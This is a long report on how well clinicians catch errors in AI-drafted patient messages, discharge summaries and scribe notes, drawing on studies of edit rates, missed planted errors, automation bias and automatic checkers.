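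Estimates of this kind probably overstate how much clinicians would change in practice, because people accept sentences they would never have written. At Sankara, surgeons sent 76% of the AI's drafts unchanged, even though the answers they wrote from scratch were only a quarter as long as the AI's. An estimate based on comparing the texts would have been that they would cut at least three quarters of every draft.

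### When the drafting assistant can read more of the chart

In *Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses*, Cao, Mastroleo and colleagues (2026) at Mayo Clinic asked clinicians how much editing a draft would need. Six clinicians rated replies to 51 patient messages without knowing which system had written them. For each message, one reply came from Epic's built-in tool and two from systems that Mayo manages itself. In Mayo's systems, one model searches the hospital record and the radiation department's database, and a second model (GPT-4.1 or Gemini 2.5 Pro) writes the reply.

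Epic's drafts averaged 2.38 on a scale from 1 (no editing) to 4 (major editing), while drafts from Mayo's two systems averaged 1.46 and 1.41. Clinicians thought about 70% of drafts from Mayo's systems needed no editing, compared with 28% of Epic's. Epic's drafts also became less complete as the questions got harder, while Mayo's barely did. This suggests that access to the chart explains much of the gap, but the systems also used different prompts and possibly different models, and the study did not separate these effects.

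The result is encouraging, especially since the team had removed simple administrative requests and kept messages that required clinical judgment. But it had also removed questions that depended on information the systems couldn't reach, such as attached photographs, and real use would include those questions.

The clinicians also estimated the editing rather than doing it. Cao and colleagues did not measure time, and they caution that a draft that seems to need no changes may still need fact-checking. That could matter more with Mayo's systems, because a draft that cites more of the chart contains more to check. The clinicians agreed least about correctness, where a reviewer's approval matters most.

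### Reading an edit rate

Hospitals like to track how often clinicians change the drafts because the software can count it automatically. A fall in this rate could mean that the drafts have improved or that clinicians have stopped reading them closely, but it is easy to present as progress.

Surgeons at Sankara probably left drafts unchanged for two reasons. Most of the untouched drafts were evidently good, since they made up three quarters of the directly edited group, and other surgeons, who did not know how each answer had been produced, rated that group more accurate, more complete and less harmful than answers written from scratch. But the surgeons who edited the drafts also told the researchers that they often let advice stand if it was "not completely wrong", even when they would have advised something else.

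A high edit rate is also hard to interpret. In *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025), doctors reviewed messages written after simulated consultations. They saw no clinically significant reason to edit 55% of the AI's messages, 58% of those written by other primary care physicians, and 45% of those written by nurse practitioners and physician assistants. So if a clinic's doctors edit half of their AI drafts, the drafts may still be about as good as a colleague's.

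The rate also depends heavily on who is editing. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, which covers visit notes, one physician changed an average of 1.9% of the AI's words and another changed 69.3%. Some of that range reflects specialty, since ear, nose and throat doctors changed much more than family doctors. But the same product is unlikely to write nearly perfect notes for one doctor and useless ones for another, so some of the range probably also reflects whether a doctor is particular about wording or will sign any adequate note.

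Not every edit improves the text. *Actionable Feedback* (2026) describes a system that uses AI to classify clinicians' edits to discharge summaries. According to the system's instructions, an edit may introduce a new error, add information that the chart doesn't support, or only change the style. An unsupported addition may still be correct, because the clinician may have learned something at the bedside that nobody wrote down.

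Bootsma-Robroeks and colleagues conclude that their results imply safe use, but they measured how much doctors changed and how long it took, and did not check the sent messages for mistakes. A clinic that wants to know whether review is working would need to sort edits by what they changed (a fact, an instruction or only the wording) and have a second clinician read some of the messages sent unedited. One of the Sankara surgeons kept a draft's advice that patients could wash their hair after one week, although the surgeon would normally have said two, and the draft was recorded in the software's log as needing no correction.

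## Errors that survive review in replies to patients

A doctor who accepts a passable draft may let through an error that is probably harmless, such as telling a patient they can wash their hair a week too soon after cataract surgery. But the doctor can also let through a wrong dose, or a reply that fails to tell the patient to go to the emergency room. Researchers have measured how often drafts contain serious mistakes and how often reviewers miss them, but mostly in separate studies and with invented patients. Combining those results gives only a rough estimate of how many mistakes reach real patients.

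### Three rates that are easy to confuse

Suppose 7% of drafts are unsafe and reviewers miss 70% of the unsafe ones. Neither percentage is the share of sent messages that contain a serious error. The number of surviving errors also depends on how many drafts clinicians use:

surviving errors = N × u × e × m

N is the number of drafts shown to clinicians, u is the share they use, e is the share of used drafts that contain a serious error, and m is the share of those errors that clinicians miss.

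Suppose a hospital shows its clinicians 10,000 drafts and they use 20% of them, or 2,000, to write replies. If 7% of the drafts they use contain a serious error, that is 140 drafts. Clinicians would send 91 of these errors to patients if they missed 65% of them, and 105 if they missed 75%. In either case, about 5% of the replies that began from a draft would contain a serious error, which is about 1% of all the drafts shown.

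That 1% should not be applied to the million drafts a month that Epic's customers were producing. It relies on a 20% use rate, which is roughly the rate at Stanford and in New York, but those rates were shares of replies, not of drafts. Only about 4% of New York's drafts became the start of a reply. At that rate, 10,000 drafts would lead to about 20 surviving errors instead of 100.

The 7% has a similar problem. It describes all the drafts in one study, but e should cover only the drafts clinicians chose to use. Clinicians throw out many of the worst drafts, so e is probably lower than the rate for all drafts. This tends to remove the obvious errors and leave the subtle ones, so m is probably higher than it would be for a random sample of errors. Multiplying an e from one study by an m from another doesn't account for this link.

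A surviving error also isn't the same as an injury. The patient may phone the clinic anyway, or a pharmacist may query the dose.

### Twenty physicians and four planted errors

The 65% to 75% figure comes from a 2025 simulation study by researchers at MedStar Health, Georgetown University and the Naval Research Laboratory. *Research Explores the Value of Rapid Testing of AI in Healthcare* is Biro and Ratwani's own account of it. Twenty primary care physicians from the Baltimore-Washington area each reviewed 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, edited the drafts as they saw fit and "sent" them.

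Four of the drafts contained errors. One had a typo in a medication's name, and another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination. The third failed to treat signs of a possible blood clot as urgent. The fourth answered a message about a child with signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as if the child had a stomach bug.

Between 13 and 15 of the 20 physicians missed each of the four errors, according to a summary by the medical reference service epocrates. On average they missed two thirds, and only one physician fixed all four. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* reports that 15 of them missed the ketoacidosis error.

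For each faulty draft, between 35% and 45% of the physicians, or seven to nine people, sent it unchanged. Another four to eight edited it but left the error in. A hospital that counts every edited draft as properly reviewed would have counted those edited replies as successes.

PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that 90% of the 20 physicians surveyed found the drafts trustworthy, 75% thought them safe to use and 70% thought them accurate. Yet 19 of the 20 had missed at least one error, so at least 14 of the 15 who called the drafts safe had just sent a faulty one.

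The study is good evidence that competent doctors can overlook serious mistakes in a draft, but it doesn't show how often they do so at work. No real patient was waiting for the answers, which may have made the physicians less careful, though people also tend to take more care when researchers are watching. They had to deal with all 18 drafts, while in a clinic they could have ignored the ones they disliked. With only 20 participants, a miss rate of 65% for one error is compatible with a true rate from about 40% to 85%. The average also combines a misspelled drug name, which may only puzzle the patient, with an error involving a child who needs a hospital.

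More than a fifth of the drafts in the simulation contained an error. If errors are rarer in practice, doctors may watch for them less closely and miss an even larger share.

### What GPT-4's drafts got wrong in 2023

The 7% figure comes from an older study, *The effect of using a large language model* (Chen, Guevara and colleagues, 2024), conducted at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston in 2023. GPT-4 invented 100 cancer patients with questions, and an oncologist edited these for realism. GPT-4 then wrote replies. Six radiation oncologists first answered messages on their own, and later rated GPT-4's replies and edited them until they were fit to send.

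The hospital group Mass General Brigham reports in its summary that the physicians found the drafts safe in 82.1% of cases and acceptable without editing in 58.3%. They saw a risk of severe harm in 7.1% and a risk of death in 0.6%.

The 7.1% is a share of ratings, not drafts: physicians reported a risk of severe harm in 11 of 156 ratings. Two physicians rated 56 of the drafts and one physician rated the other 44, so the 11 ratings could refer to as few as six drafts, if the two physicians mostly agreed, or as many as 11. The reported risk of death comes from one physician's rating of one draft.

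Most of the harmful drafts misjudged how urgent the situation was or failed to make it clear. GPT-4's medical information was generally accurate, and its drafts explained side effects at length and gave sensible tips, but they were less likely than the oncologists' replies to tell the patient to come in. A hospital that tested the model only on medical knowledge could have missed this problem.

### Error rates with newer models

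Error rates for portal drafts from 2025 and 2026 models are hard to find. In the Mayo Clinic comparison, Cao and colleagues found that newer models' drafts improved on Epic's more in completeness and empathy than in correctness. Reviewers still had occasional concerns about the clinical recommendations, and the study did not establish that the drafts were safe.

Studies of related tasks give a rough idea of these errors. *No-Harm-Jury* (2026) cites a test by Draelos and colleagues in which four models answered patients' questions. *A cross-sectional evaluation of large language model chatbot interfaces* looked at chatbots' answers about shingles. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, had physicians check GPT-4o's advice to clinicians during real consultations in Kenya. Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025),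 in *First, do NOHARM*, built the NOHARM benchmark from questions that primary care doctors had sent to specialists, and used it to test 20 recent language models and four medical search tools.

| What the AI answered | Answers tested | Share rated unsafe or harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Patients' questions | 222 questions, four models | 5% to 13%, depending on the model |
| Questions about shingles | 230 answers | 29% potentially unsafe |
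| Kenyan clinicians' notes | 1,469 consultations | 7.8% contained harmful advice |
| Doctors' questions to specialists | 100 cases and 1,000 variants | 2.9% to 24.6% potentially severe, depending on the system |

The differences come as much from definitions as from the models. The shingles study counted an answer as potentially unsafe if it left out a precaution, while Wu and colleagues called an error severe only if all three physicians rated it severe. The questions Wu and colleagues used were also harder than a typical portal message, because they were ones a doctor had already needed a specialist's help with.

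Omissions are the main problem in the newer tests too. They made up more than 80% of the severe errors in NOHARM. In *IatroBench* (2026), a benchmark of clinical omissions, Claude Opus averaged 0.79 for harm by omission and 0.16 for harm by saying something wrong, while GPT-5.2 averaged 1.13 and 0.09. Strict marking explains some of this. NOHARM's automatic grader often counted advice as missing if an answer only implied it. Many of the missing items were about counseling and follow-up, but those are the main purpose of a portal reply.

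Some reviewers of the literature are less concerned. *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication*, a meta-analysis, found generally no major harmful errors in the AI answers its studies had checked. But a study of a few dozen answers can easily miss an error that occurs once in 50 replies, and a large health system sends more than 50 replies a day.

This evidence suggests that e has fallen for the best systems but is still well above zero. The 7% figure is only a guess for a 2026 product, and it is probably too high for a good model that can read the chart.

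### Why reviewers miss mistakes

When physicians review a draft instead of writing a reply from scratch, they check it for errors rather than deciding what the patient needs. The draft's answer influences their own, an effect psychologists call anchoring.

The Boston oncologists' own replies averaged 34 words, GPT-4's drafts 169, and the edited drafts 160. When two physicians answered the same message unaided, they agreed very little on what kinds of content to include. Their average Cohen's kappa was 0.10, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. With drafts to edit, it rose to 0.52. Some of that increase came from text that neither physician saw a reason to delete. But the edited replies also resembled the drafts in what they told patients to do, and Chen and colleagues suspect that the physicians had adopted the AI's assessment along with its wording. One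 of the eye surgeons at Sankara, quoted by Sharma and colleagues, also said that LLM-generated answers "can manipulate our thinking."

Fluent writing may make reviewers more likely to miss errors, since people tend to take a confident, well-written paragraph as a sign that the writer knows the subject. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, calls the idea plausible but found no study that had tested it directly. Reviewers can also be misled by a suggestion that contains no prose. The review describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with a suggested category that they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the most experienced readers' accuracy fell from 82% to 46%, and the least experienced readers' from 80% to 20%.

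The American patient-safety agency AHRQ warns that clinicians may stop looking for errors when a system rarely makes them, a lapse researchers call vigilance decrement. It also warns that people check an answer less carefully when it matches what they already suspected. A doctor who reads about a vomiting child and suspects a stomach bug has little reason to question a draft that suggests the same cause.

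The evidence is mixed for overwork, which is probably the first explanation clinicians would give for these errors. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), specialists estimated whether the share of tumor cells in a tissue sample was above or below 25%, with AI advice and sometimes under time pressure. In about 7% of assessments, wrong advice made them abandon a correct answer. This was no more common under time pressure, but their estimates did end up further from the truth. Deadlines may therefore worsen the consequences of trusting a bad draft without making clinicians trust bad drafts more often, although a few minutes of pressure in an experiment isn't much like the end of a 12-hour day.

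Omissions are hard to catch because there is nothing on the page to notice. To find one, the doctor in effect has to compose at least an outline of the reply before reading the draft, which is the effort the draft was meant to save.

Some data from Stanford fit this account. Chen, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages*, ran an automatic error checker over 1,570 real drafts, of which clinicians had used 132. The used drafts averaged 0.27 errors, compared with 0.69 for the discarded ones. Clinicians had avoided many drafts that greeted the patient by the wrong name, included another patient's data or didn't answer the question. But the drafts they used more often failed to send the patient for more urgent care (by 1.1 percentage points) and more often left out advice about what to do if things got worse (by 0.4 points).

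We would expect this pattern if clinicians catch only the visible faults. But the evidence is very weak, because 1.1% of 132 drafts is one or two messages and the checker itself is often wrong.

### Would a tired doctor do better alone?

Advocates of the drafts can fairly object that none of this shows harm. The alternative to a badly reviewed draft is often a reply typed by an exhausted clinician late in the evening, and such replies have errors too. If drafts contain fewer mistakes than clinicians make on their own, a clinic could send patients fewer errors even with mediocre review.

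At Sankara, other surgeons judged 14 of the 144 answers that surgeons wrote from scratch to be harmful, compared with seven of the 144 that began as drafts surgeons could edit directly and five of the 144 that surgeons revised by typing instructions. The surgeons' own answers probably did worse because they were much shorter and left more out. One answer that scored badly told a patient who asked about complete rest after surgery, "Complete bed rest is not recommended. You can resume your daily activities." It didn't mention activities that could injure the eye.

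*A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* includes a study of 21 questions about the retina that found a similar result. Replies that an expert wrote with AI's help had the best overall quality, and GPT-4 alone did about as well as the experts on safety.

The Kenyan study is the most useful here because it took place during real care, though the AI advised clinicians on diagnosis and treatment and did not write to patients. Physicians reviewing the records had safety concerns about 37% of the clinicians' initial notes, and rated the possible harm as severe or life-threatening in 9%. After seeing the AI's advice, the clinicians reduced or removed the risk in 118 cases. The AI gave harmful advice in 115 cases, and the final notes included some or all of it in 67 (58%). Agweyu and colleagues found no patient who came to harm as a result.

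Clinicians let through more than half of the harmful advice, close to MedStar's two thirds, but the tool prevented more problems than it added. The two counts are not strictly comparable, since most of the harmful advice raised only minor concerns. Wu and colleagues also found that AI helped in a randomized study of 101 American physicians who wrote plans for difficult cases. Their mistake was often to leave out the AI's good suggestions.

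These results make it likely that, for routine questions, reviewed drafts are at least as safe as what doctors write unaided, but they don't show whether the same is true for emergencies. The Boston oncologists wrote short replies, but those replies were more likely than GPT-4's to tell the patient to come in. Using drafts could therefore make hundreds of ordinary answers more complete but convey slightly less urgency in the few cases where urgency matters most. The average harm rating would then look better even if the drafts did patients more harm than good.

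A randomized trial that could explain Columbia's waiting times could also test safety. Clinicians who didn't know whether a draft had been available would check a sample of the sent replies against the chart. Because serious errors are uncommon, the sample would need thousands of replies, including extra replies to patients who had described alarming symptoms.

### What could reduce surviving errors

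The US Food and Drug Administration, the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians review AI output before anyone acts on it. BMJ Future Health (2026) argues that this relies on the fragile assumption that clinicians can reliably catch a complex system's mistakes while looking after patients. *The limits of clinician vigilance as an AI safety bulwark* (Adler-Milstein, Redelmeier and Wachter, 2024) made much the same case and proposed redesigning the tools to help clinicians stay alert.

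The simplest remedy is a better draft. Reviewers may relax as drafts improve, though, and miss a larger share of the errors that remain. In the example with 2,000 replies, halving the error rate leaves 70 serious errors. Even if the clinicians missed all 70, fewer would reach patients than the 91 to 105 that did before. Complacency can cancel much of the gain from a better model, but reviewers who already miss two thirds of the errors can't become much less vigilant.

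Training looks like a weaker remedy. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes a trial with 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI. They worked through six invented cases and could consult ChatGPT, but for half of the physicians its advice contained planted errors. That half had an average diagnostic score of 73.3%, compared with 84.9% for the group given sound advice, according to Beger, in *The Question Your Validation Can't Answer*. The trial shows that 20 hours of training is not enough to fully protect doctors from bad AI advice, but it can't show whether untrained doctors would have done worse, because everyone in it had taken the course.

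**Links to sources** should make checking quicker, and they seem to help, but they also seem to introduce some errors. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, had 46 physicians in dermatology answer multiple-choice questions, first alone and then after seeing an AI's answer with its references. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong ones.

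Physicians sometimes abandoned a correct answer when the AI gave a wrong one. They kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases when none of the references seemed to support the AI's, but in only eight of 23 when at least one did. The numbers are small, and wrong answers that look well supported may be more convincing for other reasons. Nobody saw the same advice without references, so the study doesn't show how much the references themselves contributed.

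For portal replies, the most useful link would go to the patient's own chart. If a draft says "your potassium was normal" but no test was done, a doctor who looks for the linked result will quickly discover the error. Biro and Ratwani similarly suggest highlighting critical details, such as drug names, so that doctors verify them. Neither method can do much about an omission, because there is nothing to link or highlight.

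A second AI system can look for what is missing from a draft, and the Stanford checker is the most developed attempt at this for portal messages. To build it, physicians and researchers first drafted a list of possible errors. A language model then applied the list to 1,000 real messages and proposed additions, and a physician reorganized the result. The final list has 59 kinds of error in five groups: clinical reasoning, communication and readability, accessibility, bias and stigmatization, and privacy and security.

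To check a new draft, the software searches an archive of older messages for up to five similar questions, preferring the same doctor, department and specialty, and retrieves the replies that clinicians sent. A language model uses these replies, the patient's message and information from the record to check the draft for errors, and labels any it finds with the matching types from the list. The old replies indicate local practice. If this clinic's doctors normally ask patients with a certain symptom to come in the same day, the model can flag a draft that doesn't.

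A physician independently labeled 100 of the drafts, finding 102 errors. Here is how the checker compared:

| | Errors found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Without past replies | 30 of 102 | 102 of 132 flags |
| With past replies | 59 of 102 | 75 of 134 flags |

Access to past replies nearly doubled the number of errors found, without adding flags. (The physician saw at least one error in 57 of the 100 drafts, but this isn't Stanford's normal error rate, because the team had deliberately included extra drafts that the software had flagged. In the full set of 1,570, the checker flagged about 20%.)

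If the checker found 58% of serious errors and clinicians fixed every one, the 91 to 105 surviving errors in the example would fall to roughly 40. That estimate is optimistic. The 58% covers errors of all kinds, and the checker may miss the same subtle errors that clinicians miss. More than half of the flags were false, and doctors learn to click past alarms that are usually wrong. Chen and colleagues at Stanford tested the checker on past drafts, so how clinicians would respond to its warnings is still unknown.

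The choice of checker also matters. Wu and colleagues had AI models revise one another's answers to the specialist cases. The answers improved only when a strong model did the final review, and teams of models from different companies did better than teams from a single company. Models from different companies presumably miss somewhat different errors.

Drafting fewer replies is easy and saves reading time, as the New York team pointed out. Its effect on safety depends on which drafts disappear. If the software stops drafting replies that nobody would have used, N falls and u rises by the same factor, so the number of surviving errors doesn't change. To reduce that number, the hospital has to withhold drafts that clinicians would have used and that are likely to be dangerous. In Boston those were mostly replies to patients who needed prompt attention. The software would have to recognize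 messages from such patients, and the drafts were dangerous because it had failed to do so.

A hospital could measure how often its clinicians miss errors in AI drafts by planting test errors. The software would occasionally insert a known mistake into a real draft, such as a wrong dose or a missing instruction to seek care, and record whether the clinician fixed it. If the clinician missed it, the software would block the message and show them the error. Airports test baggage screeners similarly, with false images of weapons. Fifty doctors who each received one test a month would produce 600 results in a year, enough to measure the miss rate to within about four percentage points.

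If a hospital tests doctors by planting errors in drafts, a fault in the software that blocks those drafts would send a patient advice the hospital knew to be wrong. A cautious hospital could begin with invented patients in a copy of the inbox, though the test would be less realistic. It should also expect the tests to be better at measuring how often doctors miss errors than at keeping them alert, unless doctors see their mistakes at once. At MedStar, physicians missed most of the errors even though more than one draft in five was faulty.

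## Clinic letters, discharge summaries and explanations of test results

A discharge summary describes a hospital stay for the clinicians who take over the patient's care, and it goes into the permanent record. A patient puzzled by a portal reply can write back and ask what it means, but a family doctor may change a prescription because of an error in a discharge summary without calling the hospital. Referral letters and clinic letters carry the same risk.

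The drafting assistant also has a different job here. It condenses a week of notes, or a recorded visit, into about a page, leaving most things out. A reviewer has to know which of the missing details the next doctor will need, which is hard for a signatory who barely knows the patient. April Liang, a hospital physician at Stanford, found AI summaries especially helpful for complex patients with long stays whom she met shortly before they went home, according to Stanford University's *AI eases burden of hospital discharge summaries* (2026). She was also least able to check those patients' summaries from memory.

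### Errors in drafts that nobody has edited

Stanford built the tool itself and tried it for ten weeks in 2025 in a 24-bed unit. Each morning, the unit's 11 physicians received a draft summary for each of their patients, which they could use or ignore. They gave feedback on 100 drafts and reported omissions in 25, inaccuracies in 20 and fabrications in two. They saw no potential for harm in 88, mild harm in 11 and moderate harm in one. (Stanford University gives 21 for mild harm, but the total would then be 110.)

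The draft rated as moderately harmful said a patient had switched from intravenous to oral antibiotics. It didn't mention that the nine-day treatment was complete and that the oral drug was given preventively for an unrelated condition. The next doctor could have concluded that the infection still needed treating, although independent reviewers later decided the summary posed no risk.

These rates may be too low, because the physicians commented on 40% of the drafts they used but only 7% of those they didn't. A blinded comparison at the University of California, San Francisco, avoided that problem. In *Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries* (2025), 22 physicians judged two summaries of each of 100 hospital stays, one by an AI and one by a physician. The AI's summaries averaged 2.91 errors and the physicians' 1.82. Only six of the AI's roughly 291 errors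 and five of the physicians' 182 could have caused permanent harm or worse.

More recent models also make more errors than physicians, mainly by leaving things out. *Quality Evaluation of Large Language Model–Assisted Generation* compared model-written and physician-written records of a senior doctor's first ward round for patients with acute poisoning. GPT-5.1 averaged 2.31 errors per record, DeepSeek's model 2.56 and physicians 1.38. Fabrications were about equally common in all three groups, but GPT-5.1 averaged 1.45 omissions and physicians 0.68.

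A Dutch hospital asked its reviewers whether they trusted each discharge summary, which is closer to what a family doctor has to decide. In *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries*, both reviewers trusted 95.5% of 292 physician-written summaries. They trusted 85.3% of the AI's versions and rejected 3.1%.

### What is left after a doctor edits the draft

No doctor had corrected the drafts behind those figures, so they don't show what a recipient would have read. The clearest check of errors before and after review comes from an emergency department in Seoul, where six physicians wrote discharge notes for the same 50 cases, first by hand and then, at least an hour later, by editing AI drafts (Song, Park and colleagues, 2025, *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*).

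The 50 drafts contained six omissions and one fabrication, a splint and dressing that the patient never received. Five of the six physicians deleted the fabrication, and the least experienced one left it in. This catch rate is much higher than in the MedStar simulation, but it covers a single error, and the physicians had just written up the same patient by hand. The researchers did not check whether editing restored the omitted items. The omissions were probably minor, since the physicians had also left the same items out of 58% of their own notes.

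Editing can also make a draft worse. Blinded raters in Seoul scored the unedited drafts slightly higher than the edited notes for completeness and correctness, but the difference disappeared when the researchers counted only the scores each rater gave on first seeing a case.

*Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model* (Small, Austrian and colleagues, 2025) tested reviewers at NYU Langone under more realistic time pressure. Trainee doctors had ten minutes with a patient's chart, then three minutes to improve each summary of the hospital stay, whether a physician or the AI had written it. The AI's summaries averaged 282 words, so one careful reading would take more than a minute. Senior physicians then compared the edited versions without knowing who had written the originals. In 52 of 200 comparisons they thought the physician's summary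 was freer of fabrications, in 19 they thought the AI's was, and in the rest they saw no difference.

Even after review, the AI's accounts were therefore less accurate than the physicians', though usually only slightly, and they were more complete. The models were also old and worked from summaries of summaries, which often scrambled the order of events. The drafts now link to the original notes. *How NYU Langone is combating ‘automation bias’*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports that the health system plans a randomized trial of the tool.

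*Evaluating an LLM-assisted workflow for clinical documentation* (Takayama, Sado and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial in Kyoto. Seventeen doctors in an eye department wrote documents, including referral letters, for six invented patients, either from scratch or by editing drafts from a small, fast Google model. Specialists scored the documents out of 10.

| | AI draft, unedited | Doctor alone | Doctor editing the draft |
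|---|---|---|---|
| Discharge summary | 6.0 | 6.9 | 7.8 |
| Referral letter | 5.3 | 6.8 | 8.0 |

The weakest documents became the best after editing, but their advantage over those doctors wrote alone was statistically significant only for referral letters. Editing a referral letter took about 53 seconds longer than writing one, though that difference could be due to chance. The tool put facts into a fixed template, while a referral letter has to give the specialist a narrative and make a request.

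We can't tell from the scores how many errors remained, because the specialists rated the documents without counting mistakes, and a clear, well-organized letter can still give the wrong dose. *For the record*, a review of AI documentation tools (O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues, 2026), reports that AI-written letters have scored higher than manually written ones, but that quality scores do not consistently match clinical safety.

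### Notes drafted from recorded visits

An AI scribe's note should be easier to review than a discharge summary, because the clinician who signs it was in the room. But O'Kane and colleagues cite research in which 1.47% of note sentences were fabricated, and 44% of those could have changed the patient's diagnosis or treatment. At that rate, a 40-sentence note would contain about 0.6 fabricated sentences on average, and there would be about one serious fabrication for every four notes. The rate for any one product could be quite different, as *Clinical AI Scribes in primary care* found errors in the output of every scribe it tested, but far more in some than in others.

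Lukac and colleagues compared two AI scribes with usual documentation in a randomized trial. Xi (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI) scribes showed mixed effects on documentation time*, reports that both scribes improved some measures of burnout and continued to produce clinically significant inaccuracies. *Emergency Department-Centered Digital Health Transformation*, almost certainly describing the same trial, reports that well-being scores improved by 2.83 points with Microsoft's DAX and 2.69 with its competitor Nabla, and that DAX also reduced perceived workload. The well-being scores don't measure how many of the inaccuracies clinicians removed before signing.

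Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*, compared AI drafts with the signed versions of 200 notes by 73 clinicians at the University of California, Irvine, and sorted 713 edits by subject. Tests, procedures and orders came up in 40% of the edits, symptoms in 30%, medications in 27% and diagnoses in 26%. (One edit could involve several subjects.) In one medication edit, a clinician changed "one pump" of the epilepsy drug Keppra to 500 mg. Only 7% of the edits changed the tone or how certain a statement sounded.

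Clinicians do correct the details that matter most, but the study can't show how often they sign a draft untouched, because the researchers chose only notes with edits. The researchers also did not check the signed notes for accuracy, so the 195 edits involving medications could be nearly all the medication edits the drafts needed, or only half.

The same team interviewed 30 clinicians for *Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes* (2026). Some drafts had attributed other people's medical details to the patient. One recorded a spouse's organ transplant as the patient's, and another included a chemotherapy order for someone else that a nurse had come in to discuss. A clinician who was there will spot these errors if they read the note while they still remember the visit, but a specialist who receives it a month later probably won't. Clinicians also added that patients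 had denied certain symptoms. Without this, a later reader can't tell whether the patient denied a symptom or the doctor never asked about it.

In Stanford's emergency department, scribe notes include a standard section saying that the clinician reviewed them, according to *Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden*. As with a signed portal reply, the next reader can't tell how careful that review was.

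### Where the 7.8% figure comes from

O'Kane and colleagues also cite a reassuring result from an older technology, speech recognition. Human review reduced the share of notes with at least one clinically significant error from 63.6% to 7.8%. The figures come from *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software* (Zhou, Blackley and colleagues, 2018), which examined 217 documents dictated by physicians at two American health organizations in 2016. Software transcribed each recording, a professional transcriptionist corrected the text, and the physician reviewed and signed the result. The researchers compared each version with the original recording.

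| Version | All notes with a clinically significant error | Discharge summaries with one |
|---|---|---|
| Software's text | 63.6% | 90.7% |
| After the transcriptionist | 14.7% | 16.0% |
| After the physician signed | 7.8% | 8.0% |

The transcriptionists corrected most of the errors. The physicians' review then reduced the number of notes with a significant error from 32 to 17, and the number of such errors from 41 to 21. The physicians therefore missed about half of the significant errors remaining in notes they had dictated themselves. Sixteen signed notes still contained the question marks that transcriptionists leave where they can't make out a word.

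Usually, no transcriptionist checks an AI draft before the doctor reviews it. A language model's mistakes are also harder to spot than those of speech-recognition software, because they usually make sense. When speech-recognition software turned "follow up in 3 to 5 days" into "neck veins are evaluated" and "serial" into "cereal", a reader could tell something was wrong. *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice* advises against applying the older evidence directly to every new scribe, because a scribe also interprets the conversation and can leave things out or attribute statements to the wrong person.

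Some of the old errors were fluent too. One physician dictated oxycodone every four hours "PRN", meaning as needed. The software dropped "PRN", and neither the transcriptionist nor the physician put it back. The patient's other doctors would read in the signed note that the patient should take an opioid around the clock. Modern drafts may also start with fewer serious errors, so the final rate could be below 7.8% even if doctors catch a smaller share. But a hospital can't predict its own rate from the 2018 study.

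### Explaining a test result

An explanation of a test result is often as short as a portal reply, but its accuracy depends on the rest of the chart. Suppose a patient's blood test shows a creatinine level, a measure of kidney function, of 1.4. That may be reassuring if it was also 1.4 last year, but worrying if it was 0.8 last month. A drafting assistant that receives only the latest result could report the number correctly but mislead the patient about whether it is a concern.

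AI summaries written for clinicians show how this can happen. In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, one summary described a patient's narrowed heart valve as "severe" when the chart listed it as "moderate". Another, in *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, reported an abnormal pelvic scan as normal. In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, the AI wrote that a doctor had increased a diabetes drug because the patient's blood sugar control was getting worse. In fact, the patient had tolerated the starting dose, and nobody had repeated the blood test yet. These cases show which errors to look for in messages to patients, but not how often they would occur.

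Plain language adds another risk, because a simplification can mislead even if every word is true. "Your scan showed nothing to worry about" may leave out a small nodule that needs another scan in a year. In a planned study, *Artificial Intelligence–Mediated Discharge Document for Accessible Health Care (AIM-HEALTH)*, the treating physician will record the errors in each patient's discharge document, including unsafe oversimplifications. However, O´Kane and colleagues report that AI-written plain-language summaries helped eye patients understand their care.

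### How one wrong dose spreads

Suppose a 74-year-old man takes 100 mg of metoprolol a day for high blood pressure. In the hospital his pulse drops to 44, and the ward doctor halves the dose. Both doses are now in the chart, and the drafting assistant puts the older one, from the admission note, in the discharge letter. The dose looks right to the hospital doctor, since 100 mg is common and the man took it for years, so the doctor signs the letter.

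| Document | Source of the dose | Daily dose |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital medication orders | Ward doctor's decision | 50 mg |
| Discharge letter | Admission note | 100 mg |
| Family doctor's medication list | Discharge letter | 100 mg |
| Referral to a cardiologist | Medication list | 100 mg |
| Cardiologist's clinic letter | Referral | 100 mg |

Two months later the man faints, and an emergency doctor finds four documents that agree on 100 mg. Three of them only repeat the discharge letter, but together they look like independent confirmation. A drafting assistant with access to the whole chart could be misled in the same way. If its draft linked the dose to a source, the link might lead to the cardiologist's letter, which says 100 mg. If the hospital corrects its letter, the other three documents will still be wrong until someone fixes each of them.

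It is unclear how often mistakes in scribe notes spread to later records. Guo and colleagues warn that this can happen when clinicians copy notes forward. Zhou and colleagues found no sign in later records that gaps in the signed notes they studied had persisted. But those gaps were rows of question marks, which are easier to notice than a plausible error such as a wrong dose.

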